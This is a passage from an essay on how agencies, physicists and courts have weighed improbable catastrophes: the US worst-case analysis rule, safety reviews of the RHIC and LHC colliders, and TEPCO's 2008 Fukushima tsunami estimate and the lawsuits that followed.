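Government lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the first herbicide ruling. In the Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, filed in November 1984, they argued that the Ninth Circuit had required agencies to analyse every harm they couldn't prove impossible, which would "reward fertile imaginations". Kenneth Downes had set a similar standard at Brookhaven twenty years earlier. The lawyers also argued that the Ninth Circuit had misread the Galveston case, where the Sierra Club had shown that a major spill was a real possibility. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

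By then the council had its own doubts. In 1983 it had proposed that agencies analyse a worst case only if its probability exceeded an initial threshold. Some critics replied that this would weaken the study of improbable catastrophes, and the council withdrew the proposal. The threshold would not have worked in Oregon, because the probability there was unknown.

In August 1985 the council proposed to drop the worst-case requirement. In its notice in the Federal Register (1985), the government's official journal, it gave the best version of the critics' argument, which is that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. For example, the supertanker could sink in the spawning season, and then a hurricane could arrive. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told the council that the rule had no visible link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty,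 and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council also complained that agencies were spending time on documents that officials didn't find useful, and that speculation without a scientific basis didn't help the public. It later called its replacement "less sensational", which suggests that it thought the old analyses gave readers a distorted picture.

Court decisions from those years only partly support the critics. In 1985 a court in Oregon rejected a worst-case analysis of spraying against gypsy moths because it was too technical for readers to follow, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985). But the Ninth Circuit, the strictest court, accepted one for a weed-control programme in five states, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988) records, so an adequate analysis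 was evidently possible.

Defenders of the rule relied mostly on how agencies had behaved without it. An agency that wants a project has little reason to investigate how it might go wrong, and if unknown harms are ignored, not knowing about them helps the project. The Fifth Circuit wrote that agencies had "cloaked themselves in ignorance". The judges also pointed out that the rule didn't prohibit projects. The Corps could still approve the Galveston terminal after describing and considering the worst case.

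The argument returned after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people. Houck (2010) argued in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* that three existing laws should have led to measures to prevent and cope with such a disaster.

The critics were right that someone can always imagine a worse case. But the Fifth Circuit had already offered a way to limit the analysis, by requiring it only when there was some evidence and the project made the disaster more likely. The council could have written those limits into the rule and kept the rest.

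### The 1986 replacement

The council went further than that. Its final rule, in the Federal Register (1986), took effect on 27 May 1986. Agencies still had to say when information was missing, and to obtain it if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If they couldn't obtain it, they now had four duties:

1. State that the information is incomplete or unavailable. "Incomplete" meant that getting it would cost too much, and "unavailable" meant that nobody knew how to get it.
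2. Explain why the missing information matters for judging the harm.
3. Summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, including "responsible opposing views" as well as the studies that favour the agency.
4. Evaluate the impacts using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept. The council declined to prescribe a particular method, such as risk assessment, partly because it might soon be out of date.

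Agencies still had to evaluate catastrophic impacts of low probability if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason". This last phrase came from the courts, which had long held that agencies didn't need to discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

The council thus required credible evidence but set no minimum probability. An agency had to evaluate a one-in-a-million accident if engineers could explain how it would happen, but it could leave out a feared disaster, however terrible, if there was no evidence for it. The council insisted that missing information triggered the four duties and that credibility was only the standard for the analysis that followed. The trigger and the standard are hard to separate in practice, because a catastrophe without credible evidence didn't count as "reasonably foreseeable"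 in the first place.

Agencies no longer had to state a probability. The council encouraged them to when the figure was fairly reliable, which it seldom is for an event that has never happened. This was arguably a bigger loss than the worst-case analysis itself, since readers can't do much with the news that something terrible could happen if they don't know how likely it is. The council also moved the weighing of need against risk to the end of the process, after the impact statement was complete.

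The new rule would probably still have required the Galveston study. The council called its proposal consistent with that ruling, and tides and currents are ordinary science. The Oregon case is less clear. The council cited it as an example of conjecture, repeating the Bureau's view that no credible data linked the herbicides to cancer. But Belloni had heard the evidence and found credible scientists on the other side. Under the new rule, the Bureau would have had to report those scientists' views, but could then have adopted whichever view it found most convincing without calculating what would follow if the pessimists were right. A credible minority could have forced that calculation under the old rule. After 1986 the agency, which usually wanted the project, had much more say over what counted as conjecture.

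### The Supreme Court and the withdrawal of the rules

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway. Masterman (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, describes how the court traced the duty to court decisions older than the 1978 rule. If that was right, the council could not abolish the duty by changing its own regulation. The Fifth Circuit had also said in the Galveston case that the rule only codified earlier decisions. The council disagreed, saying that earlier courts had required only a good-faith description of foreseeable effects and that the council itself had introduced the worst-case requirement.

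The test case involved a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The state's game department warned that development could cut the local deer population of more than 30,000 by over half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 per cent. It included the state's view in its impact statement and stressed that effects beyond the resort were hard to predict. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Forest Service couldn't get adequate information about the herd, it had to prepare a worst-case analysis.

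On 1 May 1989, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. It held that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis, so the Council on Environmental Quality's deletion of the requirement stood. Readers of this impact statement had lost little, since they could see a state department's pessimistic figure next to the agency's own. Many projects have no critic with the expertise and motive to supply such a figure.

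In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Council on Environmental Quality had never had the authority to issue binding regulations under the Act, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to rescind its regulations, according to the law firm Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) appeared as an interim rule on 25 February and took effect on 11 April. Its final rule of the same title (2026) made the removal permanent, without changes, on 8 January 2026. The removal covers every version of the regulations, so it also ended the government-wide duties on missing information.

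The Act itself remains in force. Another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), notes that agencies now apply it mainly through their own procedures. The council still publishes guidance and a template for those procedures, most recently in September 2025, but Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) describes the guidance as nonbinding. An agency's duty to disclose what it doesn't know about a possible catastrophe now depends on its own procedures, the general wording of the Act and the courts.

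## Safety reviews for particle colliders, 1999 to 2010

During the Second World War, Edward Teller, one of the physicists designing the first atomic bomb, feared that the explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse, which would heat more air and spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. He took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculations in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946, a year after the first test.

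### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The calculation compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusing nitrogen nuclei with the energy it would lose as radiation. Electrons take energy from the nuclei and radiate it, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. If the loss is always larger than the gain, the burning can't spread.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their more pessimistic version, they assumed that every collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which was far beyond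 the capability of any weapon then planned. They also expected collisions between electrons and light to carry off more energy.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* concluded that a self-propagating reaction was not "likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. It acknowledged a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

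A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies and does not directly measure probability. Yet in 1959 a magazine reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a figure in LA-602. He had asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

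### The panel at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven, the laboratory that had produced WASH-740, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter in Scientific American raised the fear that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek published a reply to calm that fear, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions could make strangelets. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but media inquiries surged, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

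John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked four physicists to put the safety arguments about each disaster scenario into one report. They were Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. None of them was a specialist in risk, and they did not have to say how large a risk would be acceptable.

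In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues quickly dismissed black holes because gravity in the collisions would be too weak to create them by a factor of about 10²². A second fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state and a collision could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

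Jaffe and colleagues spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. A disaster would require four conditions: strange matter is stable in bulk, strangelets last long enough to matter, a collider can make them, and they carry negative charge. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth, while a positive one would gather electrons and remain harmless, like an atom. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Even if dangerous strangelets could exist, one model that they thought would overestimate production gave one per 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

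### Turning the Moon's survival into a bound

The panel also used the Moon as a comparison. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting the iron in the Moon's soil for about five billion years. If each such collision has a probability p of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number of dangerous strangelets after N collisions is N × p. Since the Moon is still there, Jaffe and colleagues took this number to be below one, so p is below 1/N. RHIC's total risk is then below 2 × 10¹¹ divided by N.

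The panel first had to correct N, the number of lunar collisions. Beams in a collider meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out nearly at rest. On the Moon, only one of the nuclei is moving, and the products enter the ground so fast that most strangelets would break up. The panel therefore counted only one lunar collision in a million.

| Lunar collisions counted | Number in 5 billion years | Number after the correction | Upper limit on RHIC's ten-year risk |
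|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold or similar on iron, at the older energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

The bound depends on which row is used. The panel preferred the first, because theory suggested that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. Requiring an exact match to RHIC gives no bound. The limits are also weaker than they look, because the Moon would still have a 37 per cent chance of surviving if the expected number of strangelets were one. A 95 per cent limit based on the rule of three would be three times weaker.

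Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to do without the theory. They assumed the worst about the correction too, namely that strangelets appear only at rest in the middle of a collision, so that practically none would survive on the Moon. They needed a natural collider, and found one in the rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Their calculation had four steps:

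1. Over ten billion years, such collisions would leave 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
3. A strangelet would consume its star in something like a supernova. With 25 billion stars in a galaxy, that makes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p such explosions a year.
4. A galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed half as many again of a new kind. So p is below 10⁻¹⁹.

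At 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's risk would be below two in a billion a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this bound also has a gap. A strangelet might last long enough to stop in the ground near RHIC, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second, yet decay long before any star formed around it. Stars would then provide no evidence about the risk. The lunar bound would still hold in that case, so rejecting both bounds requires two odd assumptions.

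The panel complained that no limit is possible if one allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Critics had told the Council on Environmental Quality much the same about worst cases in general. The panel added that an assumption that invalidates a bound doesn't make the disaster more likely. That is a fair point, but it means the panel's confidence came mainly from theory, with evidence from the Moon and the stars only as support.

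### How small is small enough?

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected that the bounds, even if valid, were not small. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance corresponds to 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kaplan and Garrick disliked multiplying probability by consequence, but Kent used the product only as a minimum, since most people would consider a small chance of killing everyone worse than 120 certain deaths.

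Adrian Kent compared the bounds on collider risk with British policy on radioactive waste, under which operators were expected to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year.

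Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told New Scientist that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept a man-made risk of extinction if it was below the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an existing risk is no reason to impose another. The bound from the stars was two in a billion a year, so by itself it would narrowly have failed the test.

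Kent said that these figures were bounds and that the true risk might well be zero. He objected to how physicists had presented them. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the panel removed such phrases and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent (2000) also noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the panel now accepted that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate all the empirical bounds. As he understood it, the US government had allowed RHIC to start partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

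I would separate the question of whether the physics was sound from whether the remaining risk was worth taking. The panel had the expertise to judge the physics but no particular authority on whether to accept the risk.

### Only survivors can look back

Some arguments from survival have another weakness. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. Even if disasters destroyed most planets every few thousand years, the inhabitants of a surviving planet could still find billions of years in its history without one. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence of how common such disasters are.

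This objection weakens the lunar argument less, because people on Earth might have survived the Moon's destruction and noticed the change. It most weakens the argument about empty space changing state, because no one could have observed such a change. For that scenario, Jaffe and colleagues had offered their most impressive bound, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold nuclei, based on the number of cosmic-ray collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us.

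Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that was not biased by our own survival. For strangelets and black holes, they used the survival of other planets and very old stars, which could have been destroyed without killing us. For a change in empty space, they used the Earth's age. If such changes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From models of when habitable planets form, they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause such a disaster, which put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion a year.

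Kent argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply to their first version, that the Earth's late formation is informative only if a disaster would also have prevented the planet from forming. A change in empty space would have done that, but an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use formation dates only for the case where the argument holds. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the factor of 1,000 came from the Brookhaven review, whose more cautious assumptions supported a factor of only about ten.

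### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was meanwhile building the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei than for RHIC's collisions. That would weaken their bound to roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and they advised finding a better one.

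A CERN study group found no danger in 2003. Five physicists, at least four of them based at CERN, updated its work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). By then RHIC had been running for years, and its measurements could replace part of the argument. The particles it produced matched simple thermal models, which indicated that the LHC was unlikely to produce strangelets.

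Black holes had become the main worry, because some theories with extra dimensions of space allowed the LHC to make tiny ones. One member of the group, Michelangelo Mangano, worked out the consequences with Steven Giddings of the University of California. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built their case in layers:

- Such black holes should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted and nobody had observed.
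- If they didn't evaporate, most should carry electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. Both are still here.
- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, those from cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. Here the survival of the Earth proves nothing.

For the last case they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star, so that both assumptions would overstate the risk. The result depends on the distance at which extra dimensions start to change how gravity behaves. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take longer to become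 dangerous than the solar system will last. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance is either harmless or ruled out by the survival of these stars.

This is much stronger than the strangelet bounds because the evidence remains even under the pessimistic assumptions. The analysis still has to be updated for each more powerful machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) contains such an update for a proposed successor.

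Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gave no probability. In a talk at Oxford, however, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ can only be the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote out what a decision-maker needs instead:

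P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total would be practically the same if the reported risk were 10⁻⁴⁰, but the correction would hardly matter if it were 1 in 100.

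The chance that a safety argument is flawed is hard to know, but error rates in other fields give some clues. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the top journals do. Most of those papers were biomedical, and the rate in physics may be lower. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though patients' lives depend on the doses. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument.

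"Probing the Improbable" suggests separately estimating the probability that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly, and that the calculations are right. The product of these probabilities, each conditional on the ones before, is the probability that the argument is sound. In 1954 Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Teller and his colleagues had worried about a similar problem when they allowed that air might burn in a more complicated way. Kent's own paper contained a simpler slip, doubling one of the Brookhaven bounds, which he corrected only in 2015.

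The key unknown is the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. In the example above, a risk of one in ten million equals 650 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. If the chance of harm given a flaw were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, a possible flaw would add less than one expected death to the six or seven implied by the reported risk of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to assume a very low chance without a substantive argument, and concluded that the LHC safety report should not be the final word.

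Critics of the safety reviews may have been too strict. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the RHIC case five years after the machine started, and their repaired version still gave a small risk. A strangelet disaster also requires several unlikely things to be true, even if the count of lunar collisions is wrong. But those judgements rely on the same physics as the safety argument, and no panel had tried to quantify them.

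Panels can at least make a flaw in one argument less likely to matter by adding independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument work this way, though they share some theory and so could fail together. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a model's predictions be tested against smaller, more common accidents where there are any. To reduce bias, they endorse a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero in which one team tries to assess the risk objectively, another tries to show that the danger is real, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. Kent wanted the acceptable risk settled well before an experiment, in a debate that included people with no stake in running it.

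## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima, 2002 to 2025

No disaster has tested the physicists' arguments about colliders, but one did test a Japanese tsunami estimate. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and it put off deciding what to do. On 11 March 2011 a wave of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese courts then had to decide whether anyone should have acted on the estimate.

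The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level of a nearby port, which is roughly sea level and is used for all heights here. TEPCO had originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*. Engineers took the past tsunami that had affected a site most, modelled the earthquake that caused it, and varied the details of the model to find the highest wave. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), this gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and the company raised some pumps. The method used pessimistic assumptions about the details of known earthquakes, but it included no earthquake source in the trench off Fukushima because nobody had recorded a tsunami from there.

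### An earthquake that nobody had recorded

Five months later, in July 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, founded after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, reached a different view. It assessed the risk of tsunami earthquakes, which raise far bigger waves than their shaking suggests, and concluded that one like the 1896 Sanriku earthquake could happen anywhere in a long strip beside the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima.

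Its seismologists counted three such earthquakes in the strip in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. That rate gives a 20 per cent chance of at least one in the next 30 years. For any stretch about 200 kilometres long, they put the chance over the same period at 6 per cent, or about 1 in 500 a year. At that lower rate, a stretch has a 45 per cent chance of having no such earthquake for 400 years, so the lack of a recorded one off Fukushima was little evidence of safety.

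The data were thin, though. The Tokyo High Court reviewed them in its 2025 judgment on a suit by TEPCO shareholders. The seismologists had treated the strip as one zone because the plate boundary has a similar shape all along it, and they gave no other positive evidence. They also disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake had occurred. The chair of their subcommittee worried that a lower count would reduce the probability and weaken the warning. With two earthquakes instead of three, the 30-year probability falls from 20 to 14 per cent. The Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish the assessment, because it doubted that such evidence could justify large investments, but it settled for a sentence in the preface about the errors in the figures. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence from A to D, giving the size of the earthquake an A but the location and the probability a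 C, meaning "somewhat low".

In August 2002 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause at Fukushima. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, then agreed to ask one of the seismologists how the Headquarters had reached its view. TEPCO later proposed addressing the matter through the engineering society's research on tsunami probabilities, and the agency did not object.

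That research relied on expert judgement. In 2004 the society asked six seismologists how likely they thought it was that tsunami earthquakes can happen anywhere in the strip, rather than only where they have happened before. Two said 100 per cent, two said 50 and two said 30, for an average of 60 per cent. That year a TEPCO subsidiary gave the two possibilities equal weight and calculated that a 10-metre tsunami would reach reactor 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years.

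### Moving the 1896 earthquake south

New guidelines in 2006 required reactors to withstand even a very rare tsunami if it was reasonable to expect that one might occur during their lifetime. The agency told operators to check their existing plants. By late 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had concluded that they could not leave out the 2002 assessment, and they commissioned a calculation in four steps:

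1. Take the existing fault model of the 1896 earthquake, which happened off Sanriku, well to the north.
2. Place it in the part of the strip that runs south from Fukushima.
3. Vary the details of the fault within reasonable limits and calculate the wave each time.
4. Report the case that produces the highest water at the plant.

In spring 2008, the estimated tsunami height was 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. In front of reactors 1 to 4, on the east side, the modelled water reached only 9.3 metres and stayed below the buildings. A wall would have to rise about 10 metres above the ground to keep the wave out.

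This worst-case estimate was not an upper bound. The engineers chose the most harmful position and details for the earthquake, but they took its size from one historical example, and a bigger one was possible. When they used the 1677 earthquake as the source instead, the estimated height changed, but the model still showed water more than 3 metres above the ground.

### Who saw the number

A slide at a meeting in February 2008, before the calculation was finished, gave the executives their first indication of the result. It showed a provisional height of "7.7 metres or more", and the minutes record no discussion of it. On 10 June the engineers spent at least an hour and a half briefing Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. The figure of 15.7 metres surprised everyone who had not seen it before. The engineers told Muto that the assessment had no clear basis but could not be ruled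 out scientifically, and that experts who would review the plant's safety check wanted it included.

In July Muto decided to ask the engineering society to study the earthquake source. Until the study was finished, TEPCO would use the society's existing method in its safety check. It would then build defences based on the study's findings. The engineers' planning paper allowed about three years for a revised method. It also noted that accepting the assessment would require defences that TEPCO could not build quickly. This was a reason to fear the estimate, but it did not affect whether the estimate was right.

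Muto told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, in early August. Other power companies went along with the plan, although someone at Japan Atomic Power asked whether such a delay was acceptable. On the same assumptions, the estimated wave at that company's Tokai No. 2 plant was 12.2 metres. Japan Atomic Power also left the assessment out of its formal check, but by September 2009 it had built an embankment and added flood doors and barriers. The High Court later called the waterproofing inadequate.

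In February 2009 a TEPCO department head told a meeting that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come. Takekuro, chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and president Masataka Shimizu were all there, but nobody asked who thought so or why.

TEPCO reported the 2008 calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011, nearly three years after receiving it and four days before the tsunami.

### The estimate and the wave

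Several sections of the fault broke together on 11 March, in the largest earthquake ever recorded in Japan. The figures below for the actual event come from water marks reported in TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* and from the Supreme Court of Japan's *原状回復等請求事件* (2022), which ruled on residents' claim against the state. Tsunami magnitude measures an earthquake by the waves it produces.

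| | 2008 estimate | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest water | 15.7 m, at the south-eastern edge | About 14 to 15 m on most of the seaward side of the main buildings |
| East side, in front of reactors 1 to 4 | 9.3 m, below the buildings | Above the 10 m ground |
| Depth around the main buildings | Up to about 2.6 m | Up to about 5.5 m |
| Tsunami magnitude | About 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Size of the fault | About 200 by 50 km | About 450 by 200 km |

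The real earthquake was more than 20 times as powerful as the modelled one. The maximum heights agree partly because the model produced its maximum at one corner of the site, whereas the real tsunami came in along the whole front. Comparing only the maximum heights would make the estimate look much better than it was.

This mismatch decided the residents' case in June 2022. The Supreme Court, with one judge dissenting, held that the state was not liable for failing to order TEPCO to act. If the state had given the order, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall against the modelled wave, mainly on the south-eastern side, and the real wave would probably have flooded the plant anyway. The judges still considered the estimate reasonable, describing it as allowing for the worst situation conceivable at the time, with a margin for safety.

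Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the ruling, also considered what would have happened if the modelled wave had arrived, and concluded that the reactors would probably have survived. The smaller earthquake would have left the outside power lines intact, and the shallower water would have spared much of the electrical equipment. But he was disturbed by how much of this depended on chance. For example, reactor 4, the closest to the incoming water, was shut for inspection, and reactor 3 was drawing outside power through reactor 2 that day.

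### Did the number oblige anyone to act?

TEPCO had defended its delay soon after the disaster. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman called the calculation a voluntary exercise that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". This argument is nearly circular. The engineering society had no model for the trench off Fukushima because no tsunami was on record there, and the 2002 assessment had explained why that record might be misleading.

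The Tokyo District Court ruled for the shareholders in July 2022. It found that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The judges found the 15.7-metre estimate similarly reliable and called Muto's decision to seek further study without taking precautions extremely irrational. The order in the Courts of Japan's *損害賠償請求事件* (2022) required Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, roughly $90 billion. The court did not hold a fifth director, Akio Komori, liable because he had taken up his duties so late that an order from him would not clearly have prevented the accident.

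The criminal courts disagreed. Prosecutors had charged Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto with negligence over 44 deaths, mostly of sick and elderly people during the evacuation. A court acquitted them in 2019 (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*), and the Tokyo High Court (2023) upheld the acquittals. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. The Supreme Court of Japan made the other two acquittals final on 5 March 2025 (*業務上過失致死傷被告事件*).

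The prosecution had not shown that TEPCO could have finished its defences in time, so the judges considered only whether the executives had enough warning to be required to shut the plant. They held that the assessment did not reveal a "realistic possibility" of a wave above the plant's 10-metre ground level, because it lacked positive support, the Headquarters had graded its reliability low, and regulators and local governments had not fully adopted it. The criminal-law scholar Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considered this the result to expect from earlier case law.

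On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the shareholders' victory with similar reasoning. It agreed that even a wave slightly higher than the plant's ground level might cut all power. But it argued that if directors could foresee such a wave clearly enough to have a duty to act, they would have to shut both Fukushima plants rather than keep the reactors running for years while builders put up walls. The plants supplied about 23 per cent of the region's electricity, and replacing it would mean burning fuel costing more than ten times as much per unit of power. The court therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown both to people worried about electricity and to people worried about accidents.

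The judges found that it was not. In a 2008 poll, eight seismologists gave 32.5 per cent of the weight to the view that tsunami earthquakes happen only where they have happened before, 29 per cent to smaller fault movements in the south, and 39 per cent to earthquakes of the 1896 type anywhere. The court read this as serious disagreement. But the last two figures together give about two-thirds of the weight to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, which is hardly the "pure conjecture" that American agencies could leave out of an impact statement.

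The High Court also gave weight to the lack of urgency among the engineers, the academics and the regulator. The regulator's lack of urgency proves little, because TEPCO had not reported the 15.7-metre estimate to it.

The judges' reasoning is weakest where they treat a shutdown and no duty at all as the only options. The owner of Tokai No. 2 had found an option between the two. The judges replied that, by the standards of the time, flood doors alone would not have been a credible response to water 3 to 5 metres above the ground. That may settle whether directors owe damages for this accident, but someone deciding what to do in 2008 could have required much less evidence for fitting doors than for closing two power plants.

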